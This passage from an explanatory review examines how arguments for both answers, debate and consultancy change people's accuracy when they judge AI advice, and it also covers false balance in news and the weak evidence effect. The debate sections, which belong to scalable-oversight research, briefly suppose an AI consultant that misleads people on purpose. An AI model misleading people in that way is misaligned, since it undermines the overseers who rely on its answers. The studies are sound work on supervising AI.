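Compared with the single explanation, arguments for both answers raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when ChatGPT was right. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so the loss outweighed the gain. These figures imply that people were right about 69% of the time overall with both arguments and 74% with the single explanation. If the percentages in the table held for other programs, people would be right more often with both arguments only when the program was wrong more than 40% of the time.

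The people who saw both arguments also didn't know which answer ChatGPT favoured. As with the decision aids, hiding an answer that was usually right probably explains some of the loss in accuracy.

### How readers chose between the arguments

Si and colleagues also asked participants how they had made each judgement. When shown two arguments, participants most often chose the one that seemed stronger (41.8% of cases). One participant complained that the supporting argument "seems like it's trying too hard". In another 26.9% of cases, both arguments supported the same answer, and participants accepted it. This happened because ChatGPT sometimes generated an argument that a claim was true when prompted to explain why it was false, or vice versa.

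These slips were useful evidence. If a program can argue only for true claims, the existence of an argument is strong evidence that the claim is true. If it can argue equally well for any claim, the argument's existence has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the reader has to judge the argument's content. Si and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, and readers probably get this clue less often from more capable models.

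Readers sometimes can't judge the content of opposing arguments without checking a source. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for career wins, with 2,326. ChatGPT's argument for the claim ranked him third, its argument against ranked him fifth, and both cited Wikipedia. Fifth is correct, but a reader can't tell that from two equally confident paragraphs.

The passages could settle such a dispute, at least when they contained everything needed to check the claim, which was about four-fifths of the time. People who read only the passages did about as well as people who read both arguments, but they took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for people who saw only ChatGPT's explanation.

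Adding ChatGPT's explanation to the passages didn't clearly help either. When the explanation was wrong, people who saw both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages. With 16 people per group, that gap could be chance, but it is also what one would expect if a wrong explanation led people to misread the passages.

### Arguments before a conversation

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*, recorded what people thought before they saw any arguments. Their 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Most participants knew little about these subjects, and their first guesses were right only 55% of the time. A language model was right on three of each person's four questions. Participants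 knew it was usually but not always right.

After giving a first probability for each answer, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers. Everyone then talked to a language model for as long as they liked and gave a final probability.

| | Conversation only | Both arguments, then conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement towards the model's answer (log-odds) | 1.60 | 1.07 |
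| Final answers correct | 69% | 73% |
| Brier score | 0.329 | 0.376 |

The movement in log-odds measures the weight people in effect gave the model's answer. A movement of 1.60 multiplies the odds of that answer by about 5, and 1.07 multiplies them by about 2.9. An answer from a model that is right three times out of four should multiply the odds by 3. On average, people who had read both arguments gave the model's answer almost exactly the weight its record justified, while the others gave it too much.

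Participants who read both arguments were not clearly more accurate than those who didn't. The difference could be chance, and neither group did better than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer from the model. When the model was wrong, those who had read both arguments were more accurate, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. Unlike Si and colleagues, they found no matching loss of accuracy when the model was right, possibly because their participants could still ask the model for its opinion.

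Readers who saw both arguments had worse Brier scores than the other group. Scores this high would normally go with much lower accuracy, so only the comparison between the two groups is safe to use. Recchia and colleagues point out that the other group deferred more confidently to a model that was usually right, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the model is right 75% of the time, someone who always gives its answer an 83% chance scores slightly worse than someone who always gives it 74%. The difference probably comes from how much individuals varied around their group's average. For example, some readers of both arguments may have become very sure of a wrong answer, while others stayed needlessly unsure of a right one.

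Some of the correction came from the conversations themselves. In 72 of them, the participant reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had argued for the right answer. In another 40, participants noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or did both. A more consistent model would have given them fewer clues.

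### Research after hearing an answer

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time and access to outside sources. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, the freelancers gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave a second probability, researched online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

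People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their own research than just after reading it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims.

One of their questions shows how easily this could happen. The task is to choose which of two Lojban sentences means "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differ in a single word, which GPT-4 translates as "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. GPT-4 also explains the opening that both sentences share. Someone who looks up the opening and finds that it does mean "At the funeral, I" has confirmed part of the explanation but learned nothing about which sentence is correct. Like the headache in the arteritis case, the opening fits both answers equally well.

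Misleading sources, as well as confirmation bias, could explain why people became confident in wrong answers. The sources available on some questions may have misled GPT-4, and they could mislead a fair-minded researcher too. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing how confident people become in the same wrong answers when they haven't seen GPT-4's reasoning. Ten people researched the questions without AI help and were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored close to 90%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but their results give no sign that seeing GPT-4's answer first helped.

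Half of the freelancers received a list of AI-written research questions to help them check GPT-4's answer, but the study didn't test arguments for both answers. The list made no clear difference to accuracy. In the funeral example, it began with looking up the deciding words but also included checking the shared opening. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead non-experts in a useful direction.

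People may use sources better when the sources are short and easy to open. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to evaluate an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants could open two documents on the same screen and then either use the AI's verdict or say that more research was needed. A third saw an explanation of the verdict, a third saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage for its certainty.

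Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no clear difference to these rates. Participants said they had relied on the documents in 68% of their decisions and on the explanation in 52%. Almost two-thirds of them opened both documents for every claim, whereas Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to sources.

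Access to sources seems to have mattered more than the type of explanation, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Everyone had the documents, so there was no group without them for comparison. Asking for more research is also easier than deciding that a verdict is wrong. Among people with no written explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups, so an explanation may partly replace reading the evidence.

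Participants who read the documents didn't always judge them well either. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

### Adding rebuttals

In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers before a judge, and each can challenge the other's argument, which doesn't happen when the two arguments are written separately. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can question the adviser. Both formats come from research on how people could supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than they do.

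The case for debate rests on the idea that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. In the Torre dispute, the debater arguing for fifth place could challenge the other to quote a source for third place. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) included such checks in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where debaters argued about short stories the judge had not read. Debaters could quote the story, and software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge could trust them.

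In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) propose a way to measure how much the rebuttals add. In their "double consultancy" format, the judge reads a full case for each answer, but neither adviser sees the other's case. Any advantage of debate over this format must come from the advisers' chance to respond to each other. The arguments in Recchia's first study and in Si's experiment were close to double consultancy.

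Early tests of debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, had mixed results. Short debates tested in 2022 did not help people answer hard questions about texts they had not fully read, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Michael and colleagues then found that judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancies, but found no difference between the two formats when GPT-4 argued. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that debates between stronger language models helped both human and AI judges when the debaters could read a text and the judge could not. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when debaters had no such advantage, AI judges often did as well by answering the questions directly.

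None of these experiments grouped judges by what they already believed about the subject. Two later ones did.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each person judged several claims from a set of 121, which experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o played both sides in debates and a single consultant in consultancies, citing sources over three rounds of argument. The consultant argued for the right answer about half the time. In both formats, judges could ask questions, and they gave an answer before and after the session.

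| Correct answers, before and after | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 64.2% and 71.1% | 62.0% and 69.0% |
| Consultancy | 63.4% and 56.0% | 59.3% and 64.3% |

Mainstream judges and sceptics both became about seven points more accurate after debates. Mainstream judges became less accurate after consultancies, which gave debate a 15-point advantage over consultancy for that group. Among sceptics, the advantage was under five points and could be due to chance (p = 0.2). Rahman and colleagues also tested whether the advantage differed between the groups, but the result was inconclusive.

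The two groups started with almost the same accuracy, so sceptics were hardly more likely to be wrong about these particular claims. A person's general opinion often doesn't determine their answer to a specific question. For example, someone who believes that masks work may still not know whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The labels "mainstream" and "sceptical" are therefore weak evidence of which answer a judge wanted to be true.

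The results are more informative when split by the judge's first answer to each claim. When the consultant argued against that answer, judges switched 75% of the time if they had been wrong and 51% if they had been right. When the consultant agreed with a wrong answer, 81% kept it. The 81% figure might suggest confirmation bias, but the 51% figure suggests the opposite problem, because those judges gave up a correct answer after a single adviser argued against it.

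Debate mainly kept judges from abandoning a right answer. Rahman and colleagues sorted the judges by their initial confidence. At every level, judges who began with the right answer were much less likely to abandon it after a debate than after a consultancy. Among the most confident, 13% did so after a debate and 27% after a consultancy. Judges who began with the wrong answer were about equally likely to correct it in either format. Among the most confident, 33% did so after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

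Judges were also better calibrated after debates, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after consultancies. The debate score is only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by answering 50% every time. Judges who were more than 80% confident tended to be much too confident after both formats.

### Judges with mistaken beliefs about science

In a paper published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people were less likely to have strong opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, black hole images and mirror molecules, which are mirror-image versions of the molecules in living things.

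Participants first chose between two general statements about a topic, such as whether people have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. Their choice showed whether their general belief was correct or mistaken. They then judged a pair of more specific statements, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and gave up. In the debate condition, they read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and judged the same pair again. In the consultancy condition, they questioned a single copy that the researchers had assigned to argue for one of the two statements.

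| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Went from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Went from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence, before and after (0 to 100) | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, and consultancy brought no improvement. The evidence that debate worked better than consultancy is weaker, because the debate group happened to start ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The gap between the final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, could easily arise by chance in groups of this size.

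The pattern of changes is more convincing because it matches the COVID-19 results. Of the people who started out wrong, 35% corrected themselves after a debate and 41% after a consultancy. Of those who started out right, 11% changed to the wrong answer after a debate and 44% after a consultancy. In both experiments, the single adviser changed more answers than the debaters did. The people in these consultancies were too easily persuaded by whichever case they heard, rather than too stubborn to change their minds, and they also became more confident.

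This harm is what one would expect when people hear only one side. Half of the consultants argued for a false answer and nobody contradicted them, whereas every debate included someone arguing for the true answer. The results are good evidence that hearing the other side protects people from a one-sided case, but weaker evidence that it makes them fairer to a side they dislike.

The results for people with mistaken general beliefs come closer to testing that. Only 20% of them judged the specific pair correctly before the debate, and 44% did afterwards, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing. But their mistaken belief didn't seem to stop them from learning. Of the 36 who started out wrong, 13 corrected themselves (36%), compared with 6 of the 18 who started out wrong despite a correct general belief (33%). With so few people, a moderate difference in either direction could have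 gone unnoticed.

Even a large difference would have been hard to interpret, because Carro and colleagues know which statement is true but not how much a fair reader should have changed their mind after reading the arguments. Someone confident that supersonic airliners never existed should need more evidence to accept that the United States banned them, so staying wrong after one short debate isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

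Carro and colleagues also had 89 other people read a debate and then judge a different pair of claims on the same subject. Someone who had read about the 1970s ban might have to judge whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. These people were right 58% of the time, almost the same as those who judged the pair they had read about. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. But 58% was not clearly better than guessing, and the two groups' accuracy could differ by as much as 13 or 15 points in either direction.

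Combining several people's answers after a debate may improve accuracy more than having them discuss the question. Carro and colleagues grouped judges who had read the same debate into threes and gave more weight to confident judges' votes. These groups went from 46% correct before the debate to 65% after it. In one experiment, people also discussed the question in a chat room after the debate, and their accuracy barely changed, going from 63% before the discussion to 62% after.

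### AI judges

Companies would save a lot of money if AI models could judge debates instead of people. Carro and colleagues tested several models, most of them weaker than the debaters, as judges of the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%.

The gains were small partly because the larger models already answered most questions correctly. To imitate people with prior beliefs, Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold either the correct general belief or the mistaken one. Debates raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91% to 93% with the correct belief and lowered it from 13% to 8% with the mistaken one. So the same debates pushed its answers slightly further apart, as Lord and colleagues thought the death penalty studies had done to their students'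 views. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the mistaken belief instead rose from 4% to 20%.

These results are weak evidence about human psychology. The models were instructed both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that keeps a false belief may be following the first instruction rather than misjudging the evidence. Rahman and colleagues got better results by giving GPT-4o the backgrounds and COVID-19 opinions of their human participants. After debates in which the debaters knew those opinions, GPT-4o judged 78.5% of claims correctly, compared with 70.1% for the participants.

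### Why a consultant is easy to beat

In the experiments by Michael, Rahman and Carro, the researchers told the consultant which answer to defend, and it was the wrong one about half the time. Michael and colleagues had good reasons for this, since it makes consultancy comparable to debate, where the two answers also start out equally likely, and imitates a worst case in which an AI system misleads people on purpose. But it also means the side the consultant defends is no evidence of which answer is right, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right about half the time.

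An AI system in ordinary use normally gives the answer it rates most likely, and is right more often than that. Rahman's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Taking both groups of judges together, they were right in about 84% of consultancies when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. With a consultant that was right 75% of the time, they would therefore be right about

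0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37% = 72%

of the time, which is slightly more than the 70% they achieved after debates. The two formats break even when the consultant is right about 70% of the time.

This estimate assumes that people would respond the same way to a more reliable consultant. They would probably trust it more if they knew its record, which would help them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The mistakes of a consultant that chooses its own side may also be harder to spot than those of one assigned to defend a falsehood.

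In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which side to argue. Recchia and colleagues used a version of it, and their participants did no better overall with arguments for both answers than without them. They wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public test with human judges and a leading AI model in which any method of this kind had outperformed open consultancy. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used AI judges to compare open consultancy with debate. Debate had no consistent advantage overall, but it helped when the model being judged was wrong.

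Recchia and colleagues add that judges may guess which answer the model favours even if nobody tells them. For example, someone judging whether an AI system is safe can probably guess that its answer would be yes. They may then start the debate leaning towards that answer, much as the freelancers did after reading GPT-4's. Carro's experiment doesn't address this problem, because its judges had opinions about the subject but no reason to think that the AI preferred either statement.

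## When balance misleads or costs too much

Hearing both sides protects people from an adviser who is wrong, but when the adviser is right, it gives them reasons to doubt a correct answer, and those reasons can look stronger than they are. Critics of journalism call one version of this problem false balance, presenting two sides as comparable when the evidence strongly favours one. Their usual example is a news report that gives equal time to a climate scientist and a climate change denier, although about 97% of climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet.

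### Equal space for unequal evidence

A reporter could quote both sides and also say how many experts agree with each. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether that is enough. In one experiment, 402 Americans each read one of four statements that a panel of leading economists had voted on, and the percentages who agreed, disagreed and were uncertain. The panel was nearly unanimous on two of the statements. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. It was divided on the other two, such as whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% to 36%). Some participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side, and knew that the two were on opposite sides.

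The percentages already showed how far the panel agreed, so the comments added no information about that. The chance that two of these economists picked at random share an opinion on the carbon tax is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87%. Yet people who read the comments saw less agreement on the two nearly unanimous statements, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the divided statements. One dissenter, asked about letting taxis charge more at busy times, barely disagreed, writing, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose."

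The distortion was clearest when participants rated agreement on a general scale. It was weaker when they estimated the chance that two economists would agree, and not statistically significant when they predicted how 20 more economists would vote. People seem to keep the numbers in mind better when they have to answer with a number.

Koehler also ran three experiments in which people saw how many critics had given each film a good, mixed or bad review, then estimated its overall score. Adding excerpts from the best and worst reviews made people distinguish slightly less sharply between acclaimed and mediocre films. Estimates for the acclaimed films fell by only a point or two out of 100 when participants could skip the excerpts, and by about five points when they had to rate each excerpt first. Estimates became clearly less accurate in only one of the three experiments, so the evidence that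 the excerpts changed people's impressions is stronger than the evidence that they caused mistakes.

Koehler suggests several possible causes without choosing between them. Readers may forget that the dissenter was chosen for dissenting, which is the selection neglect that Enke found with hidden numbers. Seeing two positions may also pull their estimates towards an even split, or the conflict may make them feel unsure. Researchers could test the even-split explanation by showing comments in proportion to the votes, so that a lone dissenter's comment appears beside many from the majority.

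In the five-finding example, using equal columns to make the display fair can reverse its conclusion. Three findings favour the disease and two oppose it, so a designer who wants equal columns has to drop one of the three. Leaving out C, the weakest, lowers the odds of disease from 1.6 to 0.8 and the probability from 0.62 to 0.44, so the disease now appears less likely than not.

Suppose a second patient also has A and B, but the only findings against the disease are F and G, with likelihood ratios of 0.9 and 0.8.

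| | For | Against | Total weights (decibans) | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | A, B | D, E | +10.8 and −11.8 | 0.44 |
| Second patient | A, B | F, G | +10.8 and −1.4 | 0.90 |

Both displays have two findings on each side. If a reader assumes the sides are equally strong, their estimate will be nearly right for the first patient but 40 percentage points too low for the second. Bars drawn to scale would show the difference.

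Without measured weights, a writer can still state where the evidence as a whole points. *A dangerous balancing act* (2019) quotes the science journalist Boyce Rensberger's definition of balance as "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence". *When fairness is flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) tested weight-of-evidence statements in three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian's view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the consensus view appeared beside it and regardless of the contrarian's expertise. People who then read a weight-of-evidence statement showed no such drop, and in some cases ended up more convinced of the consensus.

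That is consistent with Koehler's result, though it sounds like the opposite. Koehler compared people who saw both the percentages and the comments with people who saw only the percentages. A statement of consensus can undo the harm from a contrarian's argument and still be less effective than it would have been without the argument. The order probably doesn't matter much, since the comments affected perceived agreement about equally whether they came before or after the percentages.

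The effect of false balance on people's own beliefs is less certain. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017) found that falsely balanced articles lowered estimates of scientific consensus, though the effect was barely statistically significant. The articles had no clear effect on its other measures, which included acceptance of human-caused warming and support for climate policy. In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022), the psychologist David Rapp says some readers use the doubt to choose the more comforting side, reasoning that they needn't worry if somebody says there is nothing to worry about. If he is right, false balance makes biased reading easier, because a reader who wants to reject the stronger case can point to an expert who rejects it too.

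A statement of consensus can mislead when the experts' judgments aren't independent. Rapp compares the climate debate to 99 doctors who recommend surgery and one who doesn't, and most people would sensibly side with the 99. But if all 99 relied on the same blood test, and the hundredth repeated it and got a different result, the count would greatly exaggerate the evidence for surgery. In a decision aid, a line such as "overall, the evidence favours arteritis" is also close to a recommendation. It corrects the impression of a tie, but it may bring back some of the over-reliance that designers hoped to avoid by leaving the recommendation out.

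### A weak case against can raise confidence

Readers who notice that an objection is weak sometimes become more confident in the view it opposes. In *When negative evidence increases confidence*, McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) ran four experiments in which people heard two sides of a dispute, one after the other. Cases that weakly supported one side when people judged them separately often raised confidence in the other side, and this was more likely when the first case had been strong.

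After a convincing prosecution, the jury in a burglary trial hears a defence whose main point is that the accused is kind to animals. This slightly favours the accused, since kind people are perhaps less likely to be burglars. But the jurors expected the defence to make its best case, and now they suspect it has nothing better. McKenzie and colleagues propose that people expect each side to exaggerate, so a case has to meet a fairly high standard before they count it in that side's favour. When it was clear that a weak case was unbiased, it moved confidence towards the side it supported.

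*A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) tests a similar explanation with a game. A judge must decide whether five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, average more or less than 5 inches. Two contestants can see all five sticks, and each chooses one to show the judge. One contestant wins if the judge says "longer", and the other wins if the judge says "shorter".

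Suppose the contestant arguing for "longer" shows a 6-inch stick. If all lengths are equally likely and the contestant picked the stick at random, the other four should average 5 inches, so the whole set should average 5.2, which supports "longer." If the contestant chose the longest stick, the same 6-inch stick supports "shorter," because the other four lie between 1 and 6 inches and should average 3.5, which brings the average of the whole set down to 4.

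The 723 participants first said which stick they thought each contestant would show, and then played the judge. About two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these people saw a stick only an inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint, their average belief in that contestant's claim was 34.7 out of 100, where 50 is neutral. The average for everyone else was 50.1. Barnett and colleagues measured people's expectations rather than assigning them, so another difference between the two groups, such as how hard they were thinking, could partly explain the result. But the pattern is what their explanation predicts, and it is harder to explain if weak evidence simply distracts people from better reasons.

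This inference can be reasonable. The earlier reader who heard only A, B and C but allowed for two missing findings put the probability of disease at 0.60. If the missing findings turn out to be trivial, with ratios of 0.9 each, the probability should rise to 0.95. Hearing the whole case against the disease rightly makes the reader more confident that it is present, because they had allowed for a stronger case.

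An explainer can exploit the same inference. Suppose a program recommends treatment and lists A, B and C in support. Under "reasons against" it lists two true but trivial findings, with ratios of 0.9, and still omits D and E. A reader who takes the trivial findings to be the two that were missing moves from 0.60 to 0.95, though the right answer, with all seven findings, is 0.56. Someone who had never thought about missing evidence would already have been at 0.96, so a token list of drawbacks does the most damage to careful readers.

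Adding more objections won't necessarily help. *The paradox of argument strength* (2024) describes experiments on topics such as building a railway and having a full-body health check, in which clearly weak arguments made a strong argument on the same side less persuasive. The proposed reason is that people average the arguments when they should add them. D and E have a total weight of −11.8 decibans and an average of −5.9. Two more findings with ratios of 0.9 would bring the total to −12.7, which makes the case against the disease slightly stronger, but the average would shrink to −3.2. (This is a different problem from the hindsight experiments, where the difficulty of thinking up ten reasons seemed to backfire.)

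The best protection is to tell readers how the program chose its objections. Readers who are truthfully told "These are the two findings, out of 20 tests, that count most against the diagnosis" can draw the right conclusion from weak objections. It would also help to have someone who doesn't benefit from the recommendation look for objections, as in a debate.

### Answering an objection or weighing it

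Explainers who want agreement don't have to hide strong objections, because they can mention and refute them. Two meta-analyses from the 1990s found that two-sided messages persuade more than one-sided ones when they refute the opposing arguments, and less when they mention those arguments without refuting them. The later analysis, by communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe, covered 107 studies with 20,111 participants, according to PsyBlog's *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. O'Keefe found this pattern outside advertising. In adverts, refuting objections had no clear advantage, though few studies had tested it.

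The effect of presenting both sides is easy to overrate. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 design choices, including whether to present one side or two. The typical average effect was a correlation of about 0.10. If half of all readers are persuaded overall, that is roughly the difference between persuading 45% of readers with one version and 55% with the other. The effects also varied so much between studies that the version that works better on average could easily do worse in a new case, even after the researchers accounted for several conditions.

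Refuting an objection means arguing that it shouldn't count, while weighing it means deciding how much it should count. A doctor might tell the arteritis patient, "Your ESR is low, but some people with arteritis have a low ESR." This is true, but the likelihood ratio of 0.18 already accounts for those people. By the same rough arithmetic as before, someone who takes the doctor's remark as a reason to ignore the test will put the probability of arteritis at 0.88 instead of 0.56.

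A better answer would be "Your ESR is low, but you have been taking steroids, which can lower it." The steroid use is new information, and it does bring the ratio closer to 1. The two answers have the same form, and a patient with no medical training would probably find them equally convincing.

One way to check whether an explainer has weighed an objection is to ask whether they would be more confident without it. If the doctor would have said "probably arteritis" just as confidently after a high ESR, the low ESR didn't affect the judgement. An explainer can weigh an objection and still keep the recommendation. Together, the five findings still favour the disease, but by 0.62 rather than 0.96.

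A reader who hears A to E but accepts bad answers to D and E ends up at 0.96, the same as someone who never heard D and E. This reader also believes they have heard both sides, so they have less reason to look further. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* (2026) notes that a balanced message can suggest that its writer has considered the alternatives, which may make the argument seem stronger. The same paper cites research in which two-sided corrections worked especially well on people with firm mistaken beliefs, partly because they appreciated the acknowledgement. Refutation is appropriate when an objection is false. For example, a health service correcting a rumour about vaccines should explain why the rumour is wrong, because treating it as one side of an open question would create false balance.

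When the evidence is mixed, an unanswered objection should make a recommendation less persuasive. A company that judges its explanations by how many users accept the advice will see this as a failure, so it will tend to choose the version that answers every objection, whether or not the answers are good. It can still describe that version as showing both sides.

### When the evidence itself is wrong

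In the examples so far, the display distorted sound evidence. In one question from the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues, the evidence itself pointed to the wrong answer. They call this "deceptive evidence". For the ninth house, every bar under "medium" was positive, and there was strong evidence against "high". In the follow-up study, all the participants who could see the evidence for every price range chose "medium", but the house's price was high.

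The program's evidence came from the same model as its mistaken answer and contained no case against "medium", so nobody had hidden one. A debate between two copies of one language model has a similar weakness if both copies make the same error.

The program might have been wrong because it had no information about a house's size. It rated houses on their construction quality, age, location, fireplaces, kitchen and air conditioning, so it could easily underrate a large house that was ordinary in other ways. Overlap between these six features may also have exaggerated the evidence.

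The participants didn't necessarily do anything wrong. In three of the 12 questions, the program gave the wrong price range a probability of over 90%, and the ninth question was probably one of them. If such probabilities are well calibrated, following them is right more than nine times in ten. Le and colleagues picked as many confident mistakes as confident successes to study both, so the unanimous error shows how convincing misleading evidence can be, but not how common it is.

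A fair reader is more exposed to this problem than a stubborn one. People who saw evidence for all three ranges mostly relied on it, whereas those who saw a recommendation more often checked it against what they knew about houses. One of them rejected the program's answer for another house because the building was very old and they thought the program had not accounted for that. Someone who trusted the bars less might have done the same for the ninth house, but would also have rejected good evidence elsewhere.

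More pros and cons from the same program won't solve this. Readers need something to check them against, such as the prices of similar houses nearby, or the post itself in the legal experiment. Listing relevant information the program lacked would also help. "This estimate doesn't account for floor area" could have been the most useful line on the screen, but it fits in neither column because it isn't evidence for or against any price range.

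### How often the adviser is right

Even a well-made display of both sides can make people do worse when the AI's advice is right. In the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, people reporting illegal posts did 28 percentage points better with arguments for and against than with a justified suggestion when the AI was wrong, but 4.7 points worse when it was right. Whether showing both sides helps overall therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong.

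Let *a* be the proportion of cases in which the adviser is right, *g* the gain from balance when it is wrong and *l* the loss when it is right. The average effect of switching to balance is

(1 − *a*) × *g* − *a* × *l*

This is positive when *a* is less than *g*/(*g* + *l*). With a gain of 28 and a loss of 4.7, the break-even point is 28/32.7, or about 86%. The adviser would have to be right about six times for every mistake for the justified suggestion to do as well.

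| How often the AI is right | Accuracy with a justified suggestion | Accuracy with arguments for and against | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 78% | +12 |
| 75% | 77% | 80% | +3 |
| 86% | 81% | 81% | 0 |
| 95% | 85% | 82% | −3 |

The top row shows the experiment itself, in which half of the AI's advice was wrong, and this overstates the benefit of balanced displays. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right 95% of the time, balanced displays would be slightly harmful.

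The figure of 86% is much less precise than it looks. The loss of 4.7 points was not statistically significant, and with 150 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anything from a loss of 13 points to a gain of three or four. A loss of 13 points would lower the break-even point to 68%. If there is no loss, balance is worth using however accurate the adviser is.

The break-even point is lower in other tasks. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, it was 60%. For house prices, it is 76%, calculated from the rates at which people agreed with the program. That assumes everyone who rejected a wrong price range then chose the right one from the remaining two. If only half of them did, the break-even point falls to 61%.

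The values of *g* and *l* would also change as the adviser improved. People who learn that a program is nearly always right will probably check it less, so its rare mistakes would be more dangerous and balance could prevent more of them. But a better program's remaining mistakes may also be ones where it can argue well for both sides, as with the ninth house, and balance would then prevent fewer of them. A trial with a 50% error rate cannot show which effect is larger at 5%.

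The calculation also weights all errors equally. Suppose a program's mistakes are mostly missed cases of arteritis, which can blind a patient, while a doctor who doubts a correct answer usually just orders another test. If accepting a wrong answer is five times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, the gain counts five times as much and the break-even point rises from 86% to 97%. If rejecting a correct answer is five times as harmful, the break-even point falls to 54%. This could be the case for an emergency doctor who loses minutes doubting a correct diagnosis of a blocked artery.

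Reading both sides also takes time. When the AI was right, the typical participant in the legal experiment took 32 seconds longer with arguments for and against. If the delay is about the same when the AI is wrong, users of an AI that is right half the time spend less than five extra minutes reading for each additional correct report. If the AI is right 80% of the time, they spend about half an hour, because balance then improves fewer than two reports in a hundred. That may be worthwhile for a diagnosis, but hardly for a complaint about a social media post.

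A program could show only a recommendation when its confidence is above the break-even point, and both sides when it is below. This would save readers' attention for the cases where they are most likely to need it, and it fits Miller's advice to keep evaluative AI for decisions that justify the effort. It works only if the program's confidence is well calibrated. For the ninth house, the program's confidence would probably have been high enough to recommend "medium" without showing the other side, although seeing the other side didn't help anyone in that case.
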